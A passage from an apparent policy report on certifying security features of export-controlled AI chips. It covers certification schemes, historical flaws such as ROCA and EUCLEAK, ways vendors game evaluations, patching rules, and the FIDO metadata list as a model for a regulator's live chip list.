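An AI chip could end up in the same position if one company certified the key store and another wrote the firmware that calls it. The existing profile for servers, sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Computing Platform, Version 1.0*, wouldn't necessarily prevent this. It lists side-channel leakage as a threat but requires only the lightest vulnerability analysis.

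With the USB drives, the encryption was sound but the password check ran on the PC. After checking the password, the PC sent the drive an unlocking message that was the same for every password. The German company SySS wrote a small program that always sent this message. NIST initially thought the fault lay in the password software, not in the module it had certified. This was correct, but the data on a lost drive was still exposed. A regulator could face the same argument if an accelerator signed correctly but uncertified software on the server decided what it signed.

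Taiwan's citizen cards are harder to classify. The random number generator used for new keys sometimes repeated a short sequence, such as 0 0 1, over and over, according to *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*. Researchers calculated the private keys of 184 cards out of more than two million. Forty-six of those keys shared a factor that a card would produce if its generator output almost nothing but zeros.

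The generator was part of the certified chip, but chip evaluations often leave it to the card's software to test the raw output, so the fault could lie with the chip or the software. The standard self-test would not have helped much. FIPS 140-2 made modules compare each block of random bits with the previous one and stop if they were identical. A repeating 0 0 1 passes this test when the blocks are 16, 32 or 64 bits long, because each block starts at a different point in the cycle from the one before. Weak keys were also so rare that a laboratory testing 1,000 cards would have had only about a 9% chance of including one.

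### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

These cases are famous because they are embarrassing, so a regulator can't use them to estimate how often certified products fail. The best large-sample evidence comes from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active. The researchers wrote software to match the certificates to product names in the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of them checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89% were correct.

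The software linked 362 certificates, or 7%, to at least one published flaw, and 59% of the flaws became public after certification. The true share is probably higher, because the software found a matching product name for only 684 certificates. More than half of those 684 had a flaw, but that figure is biased upwards because the database often lists a product only after someone reports a flaw in it. The most common types of flaw, led by buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

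Higher evaluation assurance levels had no significant association with the number of flaws (the rank correlation was −0.02, where −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer flaws). The correlation for the AVA_VAN level was slightly stronger, at −0.08. Higher levels were more clearly associated with less severe flaws, with correlations of −0.28 for the assurance level and −0.34 for AVA_VAN. The AVA_VAN level therefore accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in severity rankings (0.34 squared is about 0.12). Some of that may reflect the products, because simple devices can reach high levels more easily and may also have fewer ways to fail badly.

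Janovsky and colleagues left out smartcards, the products in the collection most like a root of trust, because the database held only two distinct flaws for them, affecting 23 certificates. The study is therefore some evidence that closer evaluation prevents the worst flaws in firewalls and operating systems, but not that an AVA_VAN.5 security processor is harder to break than an AVA_VAN.3 one.

### Published flaws depend on who looks

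Two research teams tested Infineon hardware five years before EUCLEAK. Moghimi and colleagues noticed in 2019 that an Infineon TPM took varying amounts of time to sign, but found no way to exploit it. Jancar and colleagues listed an Infineon SLE78 card and a Feitian A22 card as apparently secure, but warned that their tests might not be exhaustive. In EUCLEAK, Roche extracted keys from a Feitian A22 card and a YubiKey, both of which contain an SLE78.

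A regulator who ranked the two vendors' ECDSA signatures by published attacks would have put Infineon ahead of STMicroelectronics at the end of 2019. By 2024 the order would have reversed, although Infineon's library had contained the flaw all along.

Roche could find the flaw only because Feitian sold a cheap card that accepts the owner's own programs and keys. The YubiKey doesn't let its owner choose or see a key, so it would have been a poor device to practise on. An AI-chip vendor that charges $30,000 a chip and sells nothing like the Feitian card may have a clean record only because researchers had no suitable device to practise on.

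Flaws can also spread between vendors through shared components. Janovsky and colleagues followed references between certificates and found 32 certificates that directly cited versions of the library responsible for Minerva and might have the same flaw. The researchers who discovered Minerva had identified only two affected certificates. A regulator of AI chips should require vendors to list every security component they license, so that it knows whose exports to check when a component fails.

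### Four ways to game an evaluation

The easiest way to game an evaluation is to draw its boundary narrowly, which breaks no rule. Patel (2026), drawing on experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory, explains in *SoK* that vendors can declare a function such as login to be another system's job, so that it is assumed to work instead of being tested. One such decision may be reasonable, but several can leave the laboratory with little to evaluate. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers couldn't connect anything malicious to its local network. The two profiles closest to AI chips similarly assume that the owner is trustworthy.

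A vendor can also look for a lenient laboratory. Suppose each laboratory has a 50% chance of failing a borderline chip. A vendor that uses one laboratory would get a certificate half the time, while a vendor that can quietly withdraw and try up to three laboratories would get an identical-looking certificate 88% of the time.

The third way is to submit a special sample, which is sometimes legitimate. Evaluators may need to see whether a chip shuts down when its random-number generator breaks, and Patel points out that they often can't cause the failure without a modified version from the vendor. But then they are testing a slightly different product from the one on sale. A dishonest vendor could pick unusually good chips, or supply firmware with extra protections that it later removes to improve performance.

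Finally, a vendor can design a product to pass the test without making it secure. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two Visa-approved payment terminals. Visa's rules required that defeating the tamper detection take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000 per terminal. Both terminals had tamper sensors, but the line carrying data from the customer's card ran outside the protected area. The researchers tapped it with a bent paperclip on one model and a needle on the other, and could record card details and PINs. Murdoch, Anderson and Mike Bond later used the case in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) to argue that the people who choose and pay for evaluations are not the ones who suffer when the evaluations go wrong.

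Volkswagen went much further by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls up until the test was over. Researchers at West Virginia University drove ordinary cars fitted with portable measuring equipment and reported in 2014 that one model emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The following year the company admitted that about 11 million cars contained the software. Comparing firmware fingerprints wouldn't expose a compute meter that cheated like this, because the chip would run the same firmware in the laboratory and in the field.

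Most weak evaluations probably involve no deliberate cheating. According to Patel, evaluators test most thoroughly where the product is easy to test, and they usually check one requirement at a time, so they can miss flaws that arise from combinations. Patel's direct experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and Patel makes no claim about how common each problem is.

### Why laboratories that vendors pay lean towards passing

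A laboratory that fails a product risks losing the customer, who chose the laboratory and can take the next product elsewhere. If it passes a bad product, the harm falls mostly on the product's buyers, perhaps years later. When the fee is fixed, each extra week of searching for flaws also reduces the laboratory's profit. These incentives can affect even an honest evaluator, who still has to decide when to stop looking.

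Commercial pressure can distort tests most easily when the laboratory has a lot of discretion. For example, a laboratory can decide how long to spend trying to extract a key, but it has little discretion over whether a signature is correct. Tests like key extraction are also the ones that matter most for governance features.

The certification schemes have reasonable safeguards against this. A careless laboratory can lose its accreditation, and certification bodies review the laboratories' work and one another's. Some of this oversight is public. For example, one security target that Patel cites records that the vendor widened the boundary after the certifier objected.

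Defenders of the schemes can also argue that they prevent flaws outsiders never see. A vendor that learns of a weakness during an evaluation normally fixes it before the certificate appears, and other vendors design more carefully because they expect a test. The Minerva tests offer some support for this argument. Jancar and colleagues found timing leaks in five of 14 software libraries but in only one of 12 smartcards, whose makers are used to evaluations that look for such leaks. The sample is too small to be conclusive, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. At least one of the cards in which they found no leak also contained the chip that Roche later broke.

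Roche has more reason than most to distrust certificates, but still advises people to keep using the affected chips rather than switch to products without a secure chip. Infineon offered Roche a corrected TPM to check, but Roche left that to the evaluation laboratory because the laboratory could see the source code.

These arguments are plausible, but the schemes publish too little data for anyone to test them. There are no regular public figures for how many products fail, how many vendors withdraw, or how many flaws laboratories find before certification. For AI chips, the regulator should require laboratories to report all three for each vendor.

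### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that the payment system itself affects results comes from the Gujarat experiment mentioned earlier. Under the old system, each factory chose and paid the private auditor who measured its emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system of assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and rechecking their work over two years. The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that publishes evaluations of development programmes. Of these, 233 joined the new system and the others kept the old one.

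In the new system, auditors received a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency rechecked a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

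The researchers introduced the changes largely as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. This matters for chips because a central pool would be cheap to set up, but repeating an evaluation would be expensive.

The Gujarat auditors mostly failed to report something they could easily have measured, whereas a chip evaluator may search honestly and still miss a flaw, as many apparently did with Infineon's library. Independent pay would make laboratories more willing to report flaws but no better at finding them.

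### What the remedies would cost for AI chips

A central pool would be affordable. If the regulator commissioned ten evaluations a year at $1 million each (an assumed figure, since public prices are scarce) and had a second laboratory repeat two of them, the total would be $12 million. Spread over 500,000 exported chips, that is $24 each, less than 0.1% of the $30,000 price assumed earlier. Vendors would pay the levy whether or not their chips passed.

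Assigning laboratories at random is harder, because perhaps only a handful could attack an accelerator's root of trust at AVA_VAN.5, and some of those would have a rival vendor as a client. Vendors would reasonably object to showing their designs to a laboratory that works for a rival. The regulator could let each vendor exclude one laboratory for a stated conflict of interest, but if only three were capable, that would leave two to choose from.

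The regulator should pick one laboratory at random to test both vendors' chips, so that the same people attack both, as in the contest proposed earlier. It would then choose a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests on both vendors' chips, without telling either vendor which ones.

Rechecks worked well in Gujarat because a chimney has a true emission level that someone else can measure. The nearest equivalent for chips is a sample in which the regulator has planted flaws. If a laboratory found six out of ten, the regulator would have only weak evidence of its skill, because the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 26% to 88%. Planting 100 flaws would narrow this to about ten percentage points either way. That is feasible for firmware, where a vendor can produce many altered versions, but far too expensive for flaws in the silicon.

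The regulator would also need to adapt a bonus for accuracy so that it pays only for attacks that another team can reproduce on a fresh chip. Paying for every reported weakness would encourage laboratories to pad their reports. The vendor shouldn't be able to veto the payment.

The cheapest remedies are for the regulator to define the evaluation boundary itself, buy samples through normal channels, keep the test workloads secret, and refuse a certificate to any vendor that hides an earlier withdrawn evaluation. None of these changes how laboratories are paid. These rules would have brought the Athena card's signing function into the evaluation, but they would not have exposed the flaw in Infineon's library, which evaluators missed even though the library was inside the boundary and they had its source code.

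## Keeping a certificate true after firmware updates and new flaws

When somebody finds a flaw in a certified chip, the vendor has to change the firmware, and the laboratory has not tested the new version. A certificate normally covers one exact version. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a guide from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF), explains that the certificate no longer applies if a product goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1. Vendors therefore have to choose between patching quickly, which leaves the chip uncertified for a while, and keeping the certified firmware, which may have a published flaw.

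Patel lists this drift as one of nine ways that evaluations fail, and attributes it to the evaluation model itself rather than to vendors' decisions. The model also discourages improvements. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) points out that vendors may hesitate to make a certified product more secure because any change breaks the certification.

Certification delays would affect location checks and compute meters more than smartcards, because much of the code in these features is firmware that vendors will want to change often. Common Criteria certification takes six months to a year on average, according to *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022). In its survey, 61% of participants agreed that this was too long for the product's life cycle, and one from a telecoms equipment company mentioned cloud software with monthly releases. If an AI-chip vendor released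 firmware every month and each evaluation took six months, the newest certified version would always be six releases old.

### Minor changes, major changes and new attacks

Common Criteria has a procedure called assurance continuity for products that change after certification. The vendor writes an impact analysis report, which describes each change and its effect on the evidence the laboratory used. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major. For minor changes, it adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate. For major changes, the laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results that still apply.

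CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) also covers re-assessment of an unchanged product after attacks have improved. Two vendors' chips can have the same AVA_VAN level even though the laboratory tested one before a new attack became known and the other afterwards. A regulator should have both chips re-assessed at the same time, instead of waiting for each vendor to ask.

The EU defined the two kinds of change more precisely in December 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the most urgent updates normally go through the slower procedure.

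The minor route also has problems. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products found to have flaws after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in place and revised the instructions to keep it switched off, which wouldn't stop an owner who wants to switch it on. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several included the claim that the flaws were outside the evaluated part, but the reasoning was in impact analysis reports that the public can't read.

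### What the EU rules require after a flaw

The EUCC rules (European Commission, consolidated text, 2025) require the vendor to record any potential flaw and analyse its impact. Where applicable, the vendor calculates the flaw's attack potential with the same points table that laboratories use. If the flaw probably affects the certificate, the vendor sends a report to the certification body. If the flaw matters and nobody can fix it, the certificate is withdrawn. If the vendor can fix it, the vendor proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate.

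Because the calculation takes the certificate's AVA_VAN level into account, a vendor could lose a stronger certificate over an attack that lets another vendor keep a weaker one. Suppose the same attack works on two chips and scores 24 on the smartcard table. It breaks the claim of a chip certified at AVA_VAN.5, which requires 31 points, but not that of a chip certified at AVA_VAN.3, which requires 21.

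A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year in total with the national authority's permission. The certificate remains valid during the suspension, but the vendor must tell buyers about it. The rules set no fixed deadline for fixing a flaw.

They do offer a way out of the dilemma. A vendor can have its patching process evaluated along with the product, and then has three routes:

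- If the patch changes only code outside the evaluated part, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays as it is.
- If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it.
- If it fixes a confirmed flaw with critical effects, the laboratory re-evaluates the product, but the vendor may release the patch at the same time.

In each case the vendor has five working days to report or submit the patch. The third route matters most for governance features. A regulator should require every AI-chip vendor to include it in the first evaluation, because a vendor that leaves it out would have to choose between keeping its certificate and keeping its customers secure.

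### Revalidation under FIPS 140-3

NIST acknowledges the same dilemma in *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated 4 December 2026), which explains that a patched version isn't validated, even though the old one still is. NIST strongly recommends patching anyway, then quickly sending the new version to a laboratory.

The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists twelve kinds of submission, four of which matter most for a chip that is already validated.

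| Route | When a vendor can use it | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| Non-security relevant | The change doesn't affect any security requirement | Confirms this and tests the new version |
| Update | Less than 30% of the security features change, in each of several categories | Tests what changed and runs a standard set of regression tests |
| CVE (a flaw in the public catalogue) | The security changes only fix the flaw | Checks that nothing else changed, then tests the fix |
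| Port sub-chip | A validated security block moves unchanged to a new chip | Retests the block after manufacture |

A change above the limit needs a full submission. For example, a vendor that changes two of a module's ten approved security services to add a location check stays under the limit, at 20%, but a vendor that changes four has to start again.

After a CVE submission, NIST normally removes the flawed version from the certificate. Until then, buyers who look up the certificate still see the flawed version listed. The port route would suit the reusable security processor suggested earlier.

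NIST calls its process for flaw fixes expedited but gives no typical duration. Records from sec-certs for two recent modules give a rough idea of how long its ordinary process takes. An Amazon Nitro module spent at least 377 days on NIST's list before reaching the final stage in June 2026, but only 48 of them came after the review began. An Intel network module spent at least 341 days, 91 of them after the review began. The queue is now much shorter, so the 48 and 91 days are the better guide, though they leave out the laboratory's own work.

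### ROCA: one flaw in millions of certified chips

The best-known test of these procedures came in 2017, when researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found a flaw in Infineon's code for generating RSA keys. An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and only their product is public. To save time, Infineon's library chose primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

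where M is a known product of small primes, and only k and a are secret. For a common 2,048-bit key, each prime is 1,024 bits long, but k and a together contain only about 310 bits of randomness. The researchers adapted a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith to find the primes, and named their attack ROCA (Return of Coppersmith's Attack). They estimated that breaking one such key would cost up to about $40,000 of rented computing. The attacker needed only the public key, which also showed whether the chip was vulnerable.

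The flaw had been in products since at least 2012, some of them certified under Common Criteria at EAL5+ and others under FIPS 140-2. It affected about 760,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to sign contracts, see medical records and vote. The researchers told Estonia about it at the end of August 2017. On 3 November, the government suspended the cards' digital certificates, the files that link each person to a public key.

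Cardholders could update their cards over the internet or at a service point until the end of March 2018. The update gave each card new keys based on elliptic curves, which the chip already supported. (EUCLEAK later exposed a flaw in Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures too, though that attack requires physical access.) Almost 500,000 cards got the update. The rest, about a third, still worked as photo identification, but their owners needed a new card to sign anything.

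Other products had the same flaw but needed different remedies. Computer makers released firmware updates for the affected TPMs, and users then had to replace their cryptographic keys. Nobody could update the firmware of a YubiKey 4, so its maker, Yubico, offered free replacements.

It is harder to trace what happened to the products' security certificates. Janovsky and colleagues linked the flaw to 16 certified smartcards, but public records often don't show whether a certificate ended early or expired on schedule. Among other kinds of product, they found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of those products had a published flaw. They infer that vendors mostly end certificates early for other reasons.

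### Which flaws an AI-chip vendor could fix

Estonia could repair its ID cards because the cards could generate new keys and most owners wanted them to work. An AI chip can't replace a device key burned into its fuses, and a smuggler wouldn't want to help repair the chip.

| Flaw | Can an update fix it? | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the location-check or metering firmware | Yes | Set a date after which its server rejects the old version |
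| One chip's device key extracted | No | Block the key and treat the chip as missing |
| Weak device keys, as in ROCA | Only if each chip can make a new key and prove that it did so | Require new keys by a deadline, then block the old ones |
| Vendor's signing key stolen | Only if the boot code already trusts a spare key | Require the vendor to switch to the spare |
| Bug in the permanent boot code | No | Stop exports and inspect or replace the chips already sold |

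If a chip uses its old, weak key to prove its identity when the key is being replaced, an attacker who has already broken that key can register a new one of their own. To replace the key safely, the vendor would need a second secret in the chip that the flaw doesn't affect, or someone would have to handle the chips in person.

Baker and colleagues accept that a bug in the boot code may require replacing the insecure AI chips. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, replacing 50,000 of vendor A's chips would cost $1.5 billion. Withdrawing the certificate costs almost nothing, but it only stops new sales and leaves the chips already abroad vulnerable. Before the first export, the regulator should therefore agree with each vendor on who would pay for replacements. Otherwise a vendor would have a strong reason to argue that any flaw was minor.

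### Old firmware and unwilling owners

Suppose firmware version 7 has a flaw and version 8 fixes it. Version 7 still has the vendor's valid signature, so boot code that checks only signatures will load it. An owner could install version 8 for an inspection and reinstall version 7 afterwards.

Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that only goes up, usually built from fuses. Once version 8 is running properly, the chip burns a fuse, and the boot code then rejects any older version. The chip can't undo this, so a vendor will want to be sure the patch works first. Spare fuses are also scarce, as they are for usage licences, so vendors should burn them only for security fixes.

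But the counter does nothing on a chip that has never run version 8, and a dishonest owner has good reason not to install it. The regulator's server can refuse replies from version 7 after a deadline, but the flaw might let the owner make version 7 identify itself as version 8.

A better design derives the signing key from both the chip's secret and the firmware version. Version 7 then can't produce version 8's signatures, even if it reports a false version number. AMD's server processors do something similar, but the protection fails once somebody extracts the root secret, as Shen and Qin did.

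The deadline also has to suit honest owners, who may need to interrupt a training run on thousands of chips to install an update. A grace period of a few weeks seems reasonable, but it should be the same for every vendor's customers. A laboratory can test the counter with the same attacks it uses on usage licences, such as restoring memory and cutting power.

### The same flaw fixed in 30 days and in 300

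In this invented example, vendors A and B sell chips with the same certificate and the same flaw, which lets an owner run altered firmware that reports false locations. The flaw doesn't reveal the chip's root secret, and both vendors use version-specific signing keys. Smugglers need 60 days after the flaw is published to build a working attack, and a laboratory needs 210 days to re-evaluate a patch. A releases its patch immediately, while B waits for the laboratory to finish.

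| Day | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers publish the flaw | Researchers publish the flaw |
| 30 | All honest owners have the patch; the server rejects old firmware | Still writing the patch |
| 60 | The attack is ready, but the server rejects its replies | The attack works |
| 90 | Laboratory still testing | Sends its patch to the laboratory |
| 240 | The patched version gets its certificate | The attack still works |
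| 300 | No change | The patch gets its certificate and reaches every honest owner; the server rejects old firmware |
| **Days without a certificate for the firmware in use** | **210** | **0** |
| **Days on which the attack works** | **0** | **240** |

A regulator that accepted only certified firmware would turn away A's chips for 210 days and accept B's throughout. In the 240 days that the attack works, a smuggler with the computing power of 50,000 of A's chips could do about 4 × 10^26 operations, which is 40 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. This assumes 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation.

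The relative gap between A and B depends on how fast the attackers are. If they need only ten days, A's chips are exposed for 20 days and B's for 290. If they found the flaw a year before the researchers did, A's chips are exposed for 395 days and B's for 665, so A's faster patching cuts exposure by a much smaller proportion. Fast patching therefore protects best against attackers who learn from published research.

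A vendor could also introduce a new bug by patching in a hurry, or use an "emergency" patch to remove a protection that slowed its chips down. The regulator could accept a critical patch provisionally, as the EUCC rules allow, and withdraw that acceptance if the laboratory finds a problem. It should also set the same maximum time for every vendor, from the day the vendor learns of a flaw to the day the server stops accepting the old firmware.

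Patching would be unusually easy to check, because every attestation identifies the chip's firmware. The regulator could see what share of each vendor's chips had the patch after 30 days and publish the figure on a live status list. Chips that had stopped replying would have to count as unpatched, or a vendor with many missing chips would look better than it was.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

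The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024, already sets some deadlines for most hardware and software that connects to a device or network (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Cyber Resilience Act*). Under the Act as adopted, the duty to report flaws began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. iTeh's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* describes a draft standard for these duties, which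 would also require manufacturers to monitor whether their updates work.

These rules would give all vendors that sell AI chips in Europe a common minimum, but they protect the product's owner. Where updates install automatically, the Act generally requires an easy way for users to opt out, whereas a location check needs updates that users can't opt out of. The Act also defines active exploitation as a malicious actor using a flaw without the system owner's permission. Smugglers who alter their own chips have the owner's permission, so a vendor that discovered the tampering might not have to report it under this rule. A chip regulator would need its own reporting duty that also covers attacks by the owner.

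## The FIDO scheme for login keys as a working model across vendors

A regulator's server needs a current, machine-readable list of chips and firmware to act on a new flaw. The makers of login keys already have something like this. A FIDO authenticator is a device or program, such as a security key on a keyring or the protected part of a phone's processor, that proves a user's identity to a website. It uses a private key to sign a random challenge from the site, much as an AI chip would answer a landmark server. Dozens of vendors make authenticators, and a bank or employer has to decide how far to trust models it has never examined. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, certifies authenticators at several levels and publishes a list of models called the FIDO Metadata Service.

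### What each level covers

The FIDO Alliance launched the levels with ten certified products, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance introduces multi-level authenticator certification program*. The table combines the Alliance's current overview, *Security Certification*, with its May 2026 review draft, *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements*.

| Level | Attacks the product should resist | Who checks | Outside certificates it builds on |
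|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Phishing and other remote attacks | Alliance staff read the vendor's answers | None |
| L1+ (software only) | Malware that briefly gains control of the operating system | A laboratory attacks it for 40 person-days | None |
| L2 | Malware that permanently controls the operating system | A laboratory reviews the design documents | None |
| L3 | Probing, emission measurements and simple fault injection by someone holding the device | A laboratory tests for vulnerabilities | Common Criteria or GlobalPlatform |
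| L3+ | Invasive and advanced physical attacks | A laboratory tests for vulnerabilities | Common Criteria or GlobalPlatform, for smartcard-grade chips |

A higher level doesn't always mean more testing. An L1+ product gets 40 person-days of attacks, while an L2 product gets a review of its documents. The draft also defines an L2+ level, but vendors can't obtain it yet.

Only L3 and L3+ are relevant to AI chips, because lower levels don't test resistance to physical attacks. Below L2+, an authenticator also doesn't have to restrict its key to signing valid FIDO messages, so software outside the device can prepare the data it signs. An accelerator built that way could sign a false location or compute total even if its key were perfectly protected.

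The FIDO Alliance gives FIPS certificates less weight than it used to. Its *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2018) let vendors map FIPS 140-2, among other schemes, to L3 and L3+. The 2026 draft accepts only Common Criteria and GlobalPlatform for this, and mentions FIPS 140-3 as a future possibility. A laboratory can still reuse a FIPS 140-2 or Common Criteria result for an individual requirement instead of reviewing the same code again.

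The Alliance's way of reusing certificates would suit AI chips well. The vendor has to draw the boundary around everything that helps meet the requirements, and the laboratory evaluates any part that the existing certificate left out. This rule prevents the kind of omission that left the Athena card's signing function untested.

Products certified at different levels may also have met different versions of the requirements. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Security Levels*, vendors seeking L3 or L3+ must use version 1.5.1, although version 1.6 is active for the other levels. The metadata service began accepting products tested against versions 1.6 and 1.7 in August 2026, according to its changelog (FIDO Alliance (2026)).

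### How a website checks a key

The check mostly happens once, when a user registers a new key:

1. The key creates a private key for that website. It then signs the matching public key and its own model identifier with a separate attestation key, which a whole batch of devices shares.
2. The website finds the model in its copy of the metadata list, which the Alliance has signed, and uses the vendor's certificate from the list to check the attestation.
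3. It reads the model's certification level and any warnings. Each certification has its own dated entry, as the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (2026) recommends.
4. It accepts or rejects the key under its own policy.

Consumer devices in the same batch share an attestation key because a unique key would let websites track a person. A batch normally contains at least 100,000 devices. If someone extracts the key from one of them, websites can't tell a fake from a genuine device in that batch. The FIDO Alliance allows unique attestation only for login keys sold directly to an enterprise. AI chips already have unique device keys, so a regulator could block one chip without blocking the others.

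The device doesn't repeat the attestation at later logins, so *MDS Validations during Authentication* (2022), a discussion among FIDO developers, recommends that the website remember each user's device model and recheck it whenever the list changes. A landmark server could get a fresh attestation with every location check, which is simpler and also detects firmware changes since the last check.

Policies vary a lot. StrongKey, which makes FIDO server software, publishes a default that accepts L2, ignores L1 and denies revoked models. The default doesn't list any of the statuses for compromised keys, so an administrator may have to add them. Microsoft accepts any certification level when a customer enforces attestation, and when the customer doesn't, a key may provide no attestation. *Review and manage FIDO MDS and custom authenticators*, from the login company Okta, explains that a customer's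 own entry for a model overrides the Alliance's.

If several governments ran chip checks and could override entries like this, a smuggler would register chips wherever the policy was most lenient. The governments would need to agree on one policy as well as one list.

### Warnings and how often the list has carried them

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2018), a draft of an earlier version, defines the main warnings, most of which have an obvious counterpart for AI chips.

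| Status | Meaning for a login key | Counterpart for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| User verification bypass | Malware can use the key without the user's consent | Unapproved software can obtain signed replies |
| Attestation key compromise | Someone has a key that vouches for the model | Someone has a key that vouches for the vendor's chips |
| User key remote compromise | Attackers can obtain or forge users' keys without holding the device | A software attack extracts device keys |
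| User key physical compromise | Someone holding the device can extract its keys | A laboratory attack extracts device keys |
| Update available | New firmware should fix the problems reported earlier | The same |
| Revoked | The Alliance no longer trusts the model for any reason, such as a deliberate backdoor | The regulator no longer trusts the model |

More recently, the FIDO Alliance added a "retired" status for models that vendors no longer support or recommend. Its *Enhancing Compliance and User Experience with Major Updates* also describes a way for websites to check a model's FIPS compliance.

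The list has very few warnings. Token2's *FIDO2 MDS Viewer*, a website that displays the list, showed more than 300 models in May 2026. Only one, a Windows authenticator from TruU, was marked as revoked, dated December 2023. The viewer gives no reason, so it is unclear how quickly the Alliance acted. No model had a compromise status, but the viewer shows only one status per model, so older ones may not appear.

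The 2024 flaw in Infineon-based keys was a good test of the system. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated the flaw moderate and said it mainly affected FIDO logins. Keys with firmware older than version 5.7 can't be updated, according to Biometric Update's *Side channel vulnerability found in legacy YubiKey firmware*. The flaw closely fits the definition of "user key physical compromise". But about 20 months after it became public, Token2 still showed five YubiKey 5 entries from May 2020 as plain L1, with their original dates. Infineon's reference design for the SLE78, the chip that Roche broke, also still had its 2020 entry.

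A website relying on the status shown in these entries would have treated a key with a known extraction attack like any other L1 key. There are reasonable arguments for leaving the entries alone. L1 certification never covered resistance to physical attacks, and a thief would need to take the key, open it and use expensive equipment. A warning might also have led some websites to lock out people whose keys were still much safer than passwords. For AI chips, though, the regulator should be required to publish warnings itself within a fixed number of days, because a vendor has little reason to ask for one.

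A warning can also take a long time to reach websites. HCL Software's *Passkey Authenticator Metadata* says that the list usually changes on the first of the month and that the company's server can download it automatically once a month. If a warning just misses one edition and the server downloads the list just before the next one comes out, almost two months can pass before the server gets the warning. In the patching example, smugglers needed about that long to build a working attack.

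FIDO Alliance guidance suggests that websites download the data once a month because it seldom changes. That is sensible for login keys but too slow for exported AI chips. The service allows downloads as often as once an hour, and a developer in the 2022 discussion expected websites to check about once a day.

### A live list for AI chips

A regulator could publish a similar signed list, with one entry for each combination of chip model and firmware version. Landmark servers and the offices that issue usage licences would download it every day. This invented entry covers vendor A's chip.

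| Field | Example | How a server uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chip A, security processor revision 2 | Matches it to the certificate for the chip's device key |
| Firmware | Version 8, with its fingerprint | Compares it with the fingerprint in the attestation |
| Test | AVA_VAN.5 with the owner as attacker, March 2027 | Checks that the level and date meet the rule |
| Signing time | At most 1 millisecond | Subtracts this from the measured reply time |
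| Known flaws | None in version 8; version 7 can report false locations | Refuses version 7 after a stated date |
| Blocked device keys | 14 | Refuses replies signed with them |
| List number and next update | 412, due within 24 hours | Rejects older lists and raises an alarm if the next one is late |

The Alliance's 2018 draft also has the last field, which matters more here. Without it, someone who could interfere with a server's connection could keep sending it last month's list, in which version 7 still looked safe. Servers should also read the firmware's status from the list and ignore product names. Token2 shows four entries whose names include "Level 2 certified" but whose status is "not FIDO certified".

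Listing firmware versions separately would fix a weakness of the FIDO list. A FIDO warning can include the version number of an update, according to the definitions reproduced in pkg.go.dev's *aaguids go*, but a website generally receives only the model's identifier, so there's no way to check whether a user has installed the update. An AI chip's attestation would show whether the update was installed, as long as the chip used the version-specific signing keys described earlier.

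In response to a bad entry, a landmark server could only refuse to accept a chip's location and alert the regulator. A licence issuer could stop renewing the chip's licence, so an unpatched chip would stop working when its allowance ran out, unless the flaw also let the owner bypass the licence check.

The regulator needs a plan for replacing the list's signing key. In August 2026 the FIDO list moved to a new root certificate, the starting point for checking its signature. FIDO Alliance engineers warned that servers without the new certificate couldn't validate the list, then added a second certificate that lets older servers keep working until March 2029. A landmark server that couldn't validate the list would have to reject even untampered chips or keep using old data. The regulator should install the next root certificate on every server well before it is needed.

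A warning on a public list would also show smugglers which chip to buy, so the regulator should have an export suspension ready before publishing one, as with contest results.

### Weak demand for the higher levels

Most vendors have stopped at the cheaper levels. The snapshots from Token2 are a year apart.

| Level | Models listed, May 2025 | Models listed, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
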